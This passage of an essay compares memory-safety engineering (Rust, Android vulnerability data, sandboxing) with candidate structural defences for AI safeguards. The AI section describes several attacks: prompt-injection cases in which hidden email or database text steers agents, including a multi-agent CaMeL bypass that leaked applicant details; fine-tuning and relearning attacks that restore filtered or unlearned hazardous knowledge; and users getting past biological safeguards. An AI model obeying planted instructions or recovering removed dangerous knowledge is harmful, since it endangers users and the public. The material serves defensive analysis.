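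Rust, a language from Mozilla that had its first stable release in 2015, prevents the same error with rules that the compiler enforces before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but no borrower may outlast the owner. At any moment, either several borrowers can read the data or one can change it. In the cancellation example, the part with the old slot numbers is a borrower that outlasts the owner, so the compiler would reject the program. These rules also prevent data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Rust still checks bounds as the program runs, but it doesn't need a garbage collector.

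Some necessary code can't follow these rules. An operating system has to control hardware and work with older C code, and the compiler can't verify either. Rust programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe" and are responsible for making it safe. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in these blocks and that most of Rust's checks still apply there. Reviewers can also concentrate on the marked code. Android's software for ultra-wideband radio contained only two uses of unsafe code, and engineers who examined them closely found a possible race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order.

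A mistake in an unsafe block can also make the safe code around it dangerous. Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, contains many such blocks. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory errors in the library, including some that entirely safe code could trigger. Rust's guarantee, like seL4's, therefore depends on a trusted part being correct, and nobody has yet proved the whole library correct.

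### The 70% findings

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that each year memory errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a CVE number, the identifier used in the standard public catalogue of flaws. The share had hardly changed in more than a decade, although Microsoft had trained its programmers, reviewed their code, added mitigations and given them tools to find mistakes. Even experts make these errors. In a talk, Miller (2020), a security engineer at Microsoft, gave the example of a memory error that Miller had introduced into the Windows kernel in 2016.

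The share was almost the same in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 security bugs of high or critical severity found since 2015 in the version that ordinary users run. About 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free. Bounds checks alone would therefore have left at least 65% of the bugs in place, because 35% were use-after-free and 30% weren't memory errors.

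Microsoft counted every flaw it catalogued, across many products, while Chromium counted only serious flaws in a browser. Both figures cover only flaws that somebody found. Fuzzing, a long-established method in which automated tools feed programs random input until they crash, is especially good at finding memory errors, so it could inflate the 70%. But memory errors made up a similar share of the zero-days that Stone counted in 2021, which attackers had used.

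### Android since 2019

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust. It left most of its existing C and C++ code alone except to fix bugs. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
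| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | no count published | under 20% |

The number of memory errors fell by more than 80% in five years, so their share didn't fall simply because other flaws became more common. The figures imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to 150 in 2022, then fell to about 115 in 2024. Google says that many of these are logic errors in Java code, such as a missing permission check, and usually expose one kind of information. A memory error can give an attacker everything the affected program can access. In 2022, memory errors were only 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Android's users were therefore better off even though the total number of vulnerabilities hardly changed between 2019 and 2022.

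The difference between languages is even larger. By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Android's developers had found one memory-safety vulnerability in that code, a buffer overflow in image-decoding software. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The developers caught the overflow before release, and Android's hardened memory allocator, an older kind of mitigation, would have prevented anyone from exploiting it.

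One flaw is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. If such flaws occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per million lines, which is still a thousand times lower than for C and C++. The comparison also favours Rust because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the team had found only a tenth of the flaws in its Rust code, the rate would be 2 per million lines, one five-hundredth of the older code's rate.

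It is less clear how much of Android's overall improvement came from the change of language. During the same years Google improved its fuzzing and added tools that detect memory errors in C and C++ or make them harder to exploit. In 2022 Google acknowledged that other factors might have contributed, but argued that the tools could not be the whole explanation because other projects had adopted them without seeing such a large shift. That is a good reason to think the change of language mattered, though the tools could still have contributed to the improvement.

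Later counts may be hard to compare with these. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that Google fixed 216 Android flaws in November 2026, compared with about 20 a month between 2019 and 2022. If a fifth of the 216 were memory errors, that one month would have had about 43, more than Google projected for all of 2024. The increase is more likely due to AI making existing flaws easier to find, as it did in Firefox, than to Android's code suddenly becoming ten times worse.

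### How long flaws survive

Memory errors in Android had become much rarer by 2024, even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages. This happened because programmers introduce most flaws in new code, while the flaws in old code gradually decline in number, as they did in OpenBSD.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long vulnerabilities remained in 11 open-source projects, including Firefox, Chromium and the Linux kernel, before being fixed. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities and worked out lifetimes for 5,436. For 1,171, other people had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. They estimated the rest from the history of the code, after testing their method on the known cases. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. By project, the average ranged from about two years in Chromium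 to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve. If τ is the average lifetime, the fraction of flaws that survive for at least t years is

S(t) = e^(−t/τ).

With an average lifetime τ of 4.1 years, about 78% of flaws survive one year, half survive 2.9 years, and 30% survive five. A flaw that has lasted ten years is as likely to be fixed in the next year as one introduced yesterday. Google uses the same formula to estimate that new code has 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the shorter average lifetime of about 2.5 years that Google observed in Android and Chromium, the ratio is 7.4.

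A simplified example shows what this means for a company that changes languages. Suppose its unsafe code adds 100 hidden flaws a year, and 75% of all existing flaws survive each year. If there are F flaws at the end of one year, there will be 0.75F + 100 at the end of the next. The number stops changing when

F = 0.75F + 100, which gives F = 400.

From then on, programmers fix 100 flaws every year and add 100 more. Now suppose that all new code is safe. Nobody rewrites any old code, but people continue to find and fix the flaws in it at the same rate. After one year 300 are left, after two years 225, and after five years

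400 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 95.

The company could instead keep using the unsafe language and get better at finding flaws. If it fixed half of them each year instead of a quarter, the number would fall towards 200 and level off, because programmers would keep adding 100 a year. If it also wrote all new code in the safe language, only about 13 would remain after five years. In this example, patching removes the flaws in the old code, and the safe language only prevents new ones. The third premise therefore gives structural change too much credit.

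Companies can't realistically switch all new code to memory-safe languages at once. Google simulated a switch that took ten years, in a code base that doubled in size every six years. The number of memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

The change of language alone probably doesn't explain all of Android's improvement. By the same arithmetic, if Android's programmers had written no unsafe code after 2019, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, about 14% of the memory errors would have remained in 2024. Reports of these errors actually fell to 16% of their 2019 level, even though the team was still adding a lot of C++. Google suggests that its work to make older code safer may explain why the results were better than in its simulation.

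Lifetime measurements leave out every flaw that nobody has found, so the true average could be much longer. The average age of the flaws that programmers fixed also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely reason is that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, though it might be that they were running out of recent flaws. The team also saw no sign that modern fuzzing tools had shortened the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux, some of which had lasted more than 13 years. An attacker needs only one of the 95 flaws left in the example, and an AI model may now find it much faster than a person could have in 2022.

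### Sandboxes and site isolation

Since old flaws last for years, browser makers also limit how much damage each one can do. Chromium's designers assume that the code that displays web pages has exploitable flaws, so they run it in its own process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from other programs' memory. A sandbox prevents this process from opening the user's files or installing software, so it has to send requests to a more privileged part of the browser. Chromium's *Top security things for Chromies to remember* tells the programmers of that part to treat every such request as if an attacker had written it.

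The browser sandbox protects the computer, but at first it did less to protect websites from one another. Two sites could share a process, so an attacker who used a malicious page to take over the process might read the bank statement open in another tab. Site isolation gives each site its own process. A malicious page can still exploit a browser flaw, but the attacker then controls only a process that contains that site's own data.

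Isolation is a mitigation in that it leaves flaws in place. But it also works like a structural change, because no flaw in the code that displays web pages is enough by itself to take over the computer. Attackers need another flaw, such as one in the operating system, to escape the sandbox.

The Chromium project says that this architecture has only just kept it ahead of attackers and is reaching its limits. Each additional process uses memory, which forces Android phones to close other apps and tabs more often. Some parts of the browser still handle data for many sites at once, including the network service, a large C++ program that reads complicated input from anyone on the internet. Running a separate network service for each site would be safer but would require far too many processes. Google (2021) concluded that Chrome could no longer rely on isolation and fuzzing alone to defeat real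 attacks.

Memory-safe languages can make some sandboxing unnecessary. Chromium allows code to have at most two of three risky properties: handling untrusted input, being written in an unsafe language, and running with high privileges. A C++ program that reads images from the web therefore has to run in a sandbox, and starting another process sometimes takes so many computing resources that developers have to abandon a feature. A Rust program can read the same images without a sandbox. Chromium has since replaced its software for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions.

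### Removing dangerous features

Sometimes engineers can remove the vulnerable feature. For years, exploit kits used vulnerabilities in Adobe's Flash, which played videos and games on websites. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020 and browser makers removed it, so any remaining flaws no longer affected people with an up-to-date browser. Users lost little, because browsers could by then play videos and games without Flash. Even so, this was ten years after Steve Jobs had publicly explained why Apple would not allow Flash on the iPhone.

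Office macros were harder to give up. A macro is a small program inside a document, and many companies use macros to automate their accounts. Criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to click the button that allowed them to run. Rust would not have prevented this, because the macros worked as Microsoft had designed them to. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. It briefly reversed the decision after users complained, then went ahead. This removed a very easy method of attack, but people were still willing to follow a stranger's instructions. Criminals switched to other attachments, such as disk images and shortcut files, and later to persuading victims to type in harmful commands themselves.

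As memory errors became scarcer, attackers moved on to other kinds of flaw, many of them in poorly protected business equipment. Removing a class of flaw is worthwhile if the remaining attacks are harder to carry out or less harmful. Miller reported that this was true of much of Microsoft's software by 2020, when broad exploitation of its vulnerabilities had become uncommon. When attackers did exploit a vulnerability, they usually used it first as a zero-day against chosen targets.

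### Why adoption took decades

Lisp had garbage collection by about 1960, and some Algol compilers checked array bounds in the same decade. Java brought both to a wide audience in 1995. Yet programmers kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++, and the Linux kernel did not support Rust until 2022, 34 years after the Morris worm.

Speed was one reason developers kept using C and C++. Microsoft acknowledged in 2019 that C++ was extremely fast, used little memory, behaved predictably and ran on almost every kind of machine. Java and similar languages could not match this in a kernel, and tools that checked every memory access in C had been too slow for everyday use. Rust removed much of this objection. On Android, it also seems to make development faster. The Android team has to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and spends about 25%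 less time reviewing Rust code. The comparison covers similar programmers and changes of similar size, but the tasks may differ, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

The amount of existing code was another obstacle. DARPA (2024) notes that C dates from the 1970s and is now used in everything from smartphones to space vehicles. Dan Wallach, who managed DARPA's research on the problem, told Hurley (2024) that organisations can't afford to pay enough people to rewrite all of this code by hand. In 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects were in memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes into a program that decades of use have tested.

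Software makers also had little reason to hurry. A company that changes languages pays for the tools and training, while its customers bear most of the losses from break-ins. Customers can easily see which of two programs is faster but can't see which has fewer memory errors. The benefit also arrives slowly. In the example above, three-quarters of the flaws remain a year after the company stops writing unsafe code, so a manager with an annual budget would have little improvement to show.

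Governments have tried to change this mainly through advice. In 2024 the White House's cyber office called on the industry to adopt memory-safe languages widely, and in June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency published joint guidance on how to do so. The Rust Project says the US government has called unsafe languages a "threat to national security". But Google and Microsoft had already begun to switch by then, and smaller companies that follow the advice still have to pay for the change themselves.

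### Translating C into Rust

Automated translation could make the old code much cheaper to replace. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Wallach (2026) reported that six teams had started work in June 2025, and that the first tests used small C programs written for the purpose. Wallach also showed a login program with the same kind of flaw as the theatre's booking form. A long password would overflow an eight-character buffer and overwrite the value that recorded whether the password was correct. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without the fixed-size buffer, which removed the flaw.

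A more literal translation from C to Rust can preserve the original's memory-safety risks. *C2Rust*, an older tool, converts code line by line, but *C2RustXW* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the resulting functions are still unsafe. AI models write more natural Rust but have trouble with large programs. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the many connections between files. When a model misses these connections, its translations of different files are inconsistent, and the program may not compile or may behave differently from the original. The paper's method divides the program into units and translates each unit after the ones it depends on.

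By 2026, companies were already using AI to rewrite software in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new versions on the same large set of generated inputs and compares the results. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but the AI still needed human supervision. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of Rust and says a rewrite of that size would have been too expensive for anyone before AI agents. This is evidence that rewriting has become cheaper, but not that the rewritten software is more secure.

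Others expect the work to take years. *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is paying for a three-year research project to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C into Rust.

In 2024 Google advised against rewriting all old code, because its flaws would run out anyway and the effort would do more good elsewhere. That advice was sound when rewriting took a lot of work and old flaws were hard to find, but AI is changing both. The case for translating old code into a memory-safe language is now strongest for code that reads untrusted files, such as image libraries, where a single remaining flaw may be enough for an attack. But a faithful translation will also reproduce the original's logic errors, and differential fuzzing won't catch them because it treats the old program's behaviour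 as correct.

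## Possible structural changes in AI safeguards

Memory-safe languages work because engineers can define a memory error exactly and design the language to block every one. Nobody can define harmful help that precisely, but researchers, companies and governments are trying several changes that might give AI models some of the same protection.

A structural change should meet three tests. It should remove a class of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It should hold against adaptive attackers, who know how it works. Any added expense, slowdown or loss of usefulness should be tolerable. Rust meets all three for memory errors, apart from mistakes in unsafe code. Stack canaries did not hold against adaptive attackers, and the tools that checked every memory access in C were too slow.

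### Removing the knowledge

A jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. Developers train a language model on a collection of text, a stage called pretraining, before they teach it to refuse requests. If they remove text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, an attacker who gets past the refusals should be able to extract little about that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed, and a small classifier could then identify the dangerous ones among the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every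 flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used the classifier to restore harmless science articles for the last part of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a bioweapon maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

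The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on papers about hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps would take about ten hours on a rented processor and cost $50. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of papers and some skill in training models. The paper's own experiments used models that predict protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins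 restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Filtering therefore does not protect open-weight models against an adaptive attacker who has the missing data.

Hosted models are a better case, because the developer controls who may fine-tune them and on what. Users can still paste information into the conversation, though. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with abstracts containing the answers, the models did well. They point out that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact, but someone who can't make sense of fifty papers they have collected might still gain a great deal from a model that can. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics, made the models worse at using supplied passages. None of the defences withstood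 supplied passages and fine-tuning together.

It is uncertain whether filtering training data would work on much larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so an article on drought could lose its one sentence about disease and keep the rest. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger and can also infer facts they were never taught.

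Rathi and Radford found that, with their best filter, a model ignorant of a subject could still learn to refuse questions about it, which some had worried was not possible. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions.

Pretraining is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a model they already have, which is known as unlearning. One of the best methods, RMU, trains the model until dangerous text produces nearly random activations inside it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times fewer tokens to restore the lost ability after RMU than after word-by-word filtering, though only 1.5 times fewer than after document filtering. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known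 unlearning methods. Some slowed relearning when training steps were small, but none prevented it once the testers had tried enough step sizes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust method but still warns developers not to trust unlearning as a complete guarantee. Unlearning is a mitigation because it seems mostly to hide knowledge, which would explain why a little training brings it back.

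Filtering a hosted model's training data is the closest developers can get to a structural change in the model itself, provided the harm depends on particular facts. Filtering does much less where the harm depends on a skill that also has legitimate uses. For example, a model must be able to recognise security flaws to repair them, and a fraudster needs little more than a model that writes well. The filter costs almost nothing to run, but it removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need as well as terrorists, and a developer who removes too much can't fully correct the mistake without more training.

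### Separating instructions from data

SQL injection became rare once programmers separated commands from data, but David C sees no way to do the same inside a language model. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models inherently confusable, and thinks that labelling outside text as data, or training a model to ignore instructions in it, will make attacks harder without preventing them. One rule of thumb for limiting the damage is that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

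CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds the missing separation around the model. Suppose the theatre's manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's customer emails and send the summary to the box office, but one email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger.

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the box office.
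2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It stores the emails where the planning model can't read them.
3. A quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything to anyone.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks a policy, such as a rule that customer details may go only to staff.

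The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, so it may spoil the summary but can't add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to control-flow integrity, the older defence that restricts where a program can go next. An email can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows.

The protection has gaps. If the plan is to reply to whatever address an email gives, the attacker can choose the address, and only the policy check can stop the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove that no information leaks. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

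Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap when several AI agents work together, each with its own CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent kept the data away from its own planning model, as it should, but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to Julie. The fix was to pass the summary through a separate channel that the messaging agent's planning model can't read.

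They then ran a fixed set of attacks on five language models, with the policy checks switched off. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the extra channel. The 0.2% is an example of how averages mislead, since the researchers had already built an attack that got through that arrangement. The case for the extended version rests more on its design than on its score. The extended version reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

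CaMeL can therefore reasonably be called a structural change in the defense against prompt injection. It blocks a class of attack in which planted text makes an assistant do something its user never asked for. Even an attacker who knows exactly how CaMeL works has to find a mistake in the interpreter or the policy. The drawbacks of using it are also shrinking as models improve.

CaMeL does very little against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user whose instructions it protects. If the manager asks for a poison recipe, the planning model receives the request as trusted input. A policy could still prevent a malicious user's agent from making payments or contacting strangers, but it wouldn't stop the user from seeing the recipe.

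### Restricting access

A developer can also change who gets the dangerous help. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic made Fable's safeguards cautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division for version 5.1 in September, and Anthropic kept it in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

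Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 2,000 biologists who work on dangerous viruses and ten people who would misuse the same help. The developer can't tell the two groups apart by their questions, so it must either help all 2,010 or refuse them all. If it can verify 1,800 of the biologists and give them separate access, it can refuse everyone else, and only 200 legitimate researchers go without help. Tiers therefore make strict safeguards easier to tolerate, and they also address the problem of the nurse and the poisoner, because the developer no longer has to judge a request by its wording alone.

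But tiers don't remove a class of attack. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have much of what the vetted customers have. Attackers can also get around the vetting by stealing an approved account or joining an approved organisation. Checks on identity and employment reveal little about intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory, who would have passed almost any check, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

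Ordinary professionals may also evade the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm. Some may have had no approved way to do their work, a drawback of tiered access that mostly affects researchers in restricted countries or without a well-known employer.

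Tiers would be stronger if the public version lacked the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a hosted model's training data and then let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use supplied passages, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would be useful here. Maiwald and colleagues describe training a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of its parameters. Developers can then delete that part from the public copy and keep it in the restricted one. Jailbreaking the public copy would then yield much less dangerous knowledge.

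### Restricting the physical step

Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening doesn't depend on which model the customer used or whether they jailbroke it, so it also applies to customers who used open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

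On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that tightens US rules on buying and making synthetic DNA and RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy in detail. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. NIST will test the screening systems by attacking them, whereas the earlier rules relied on suppliers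 to vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The screening requirement exempts private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that careful firms have had to compete with careless ones. Two bills in Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market. Other countries are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

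Partial coverage is a weakness, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. If exactly 80% screened perfectly, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a one in five chance of getting the order and would otherwise trigger an alarm. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

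Adaptive attackers can try to disguise what they order by using AI tools to redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the list. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs, which their makers had recently patched to cope with AI designs, on redesigned sequences cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. The result is reassuring about those programs, but it also fits a familiar cycle of attack and patch, and Horvitz calls it urgent to develop other approaches.

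Screening is best thought of as a strong mitigation at a point that one kind of attacker can't easily avoid. It would do nothing about chemical weapons, computer intrusions or fraud. Each of those has its own physical or financial bottlenecks, such as buying restricted chemicals or transferring stolen money, though computer intrusions have fewer than the others.

### Known remedies and unknown ones

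Software engineers often knew how to prevent a flaw, such as a buffer overflow or SQL injection, long before most programs used the fix, and slow adoption accounted for most of the delay.

AI developers could move much faster, because they replace their models every few months and can update a hosted model for everyone at once. If someone found a general fix for jailbreaks tomorrow, the leading hosted models might all have it within about a year.

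Nobody knows of a structural remedy for jailbreaks. The wait for one would include both the time to find it and the time to adopt it, and the history of software is mostly evidence about adoption. It gives no basis for predicting whether the search will take two years or fifty, or fail. The sixty years between the first bounds checks and Rust in Linux therefore can't be used to forecast how long a remedy would take, and neither can the speed at which AI companies work.

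DNA screening has seen the kind of delay that is typical of software. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the delay to voluntary government guidance in 2010. In 2023 the government made screening a condition of federal funding, but a new executive order overrode this in mid-2025. The latest policy takes full effect in October 2027, 17 years after the original guidance, and still doesn't cover private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. American DNA manufacturers, which the rule would regulate, also signed the letter, so the remaining obstacle is mostly political.

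### Can anyone separate capability from misuse?

Optimists can point to Rust, whose design removed most of an old tradeoff between memory safety and speed. The tradeoff between capability and safety in AI models might also result from how developers currently build them.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge divides more neatly than one would expect. Although medicine and biology overlap a great deal, Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge and only a little of its knowledge of biology. When Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, increasing the models' size brought only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, but even the top of that range is well below 99%.

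Pessimists reply that these were small models with narrow gaps in their knowledge, and that capable models learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford themselves recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional phrases left in a collection of English documents. A model that understands biochemistry, can read a scientific paper and can plan an experiment may be able to work out much of what a filter removed, and honest users pay for all three abilities.

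Much of this disagreement is about how much dangerous help consists of particular facts rather than general skill. A developer could settle part of it by training a model of the largest current size without virology, giving it a library, and having experts measure how much of the missing subject it could reconstruct. If it could reconstruct very little, filtering would deserve far more investment than it gets. It is already fairly clear that dangerous help with hacking consists largely of general skill. Models have found hundreds of flaws in Firefox for its defenders, and an attacker would want the same ability.

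Even perfect filtering would leave some of the difficulty. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question, and no change to the model's knowledge can help one without helping the other. To tell them apart, the developer would have to know something about the person asking, but most people use chatbots without proving who they are.
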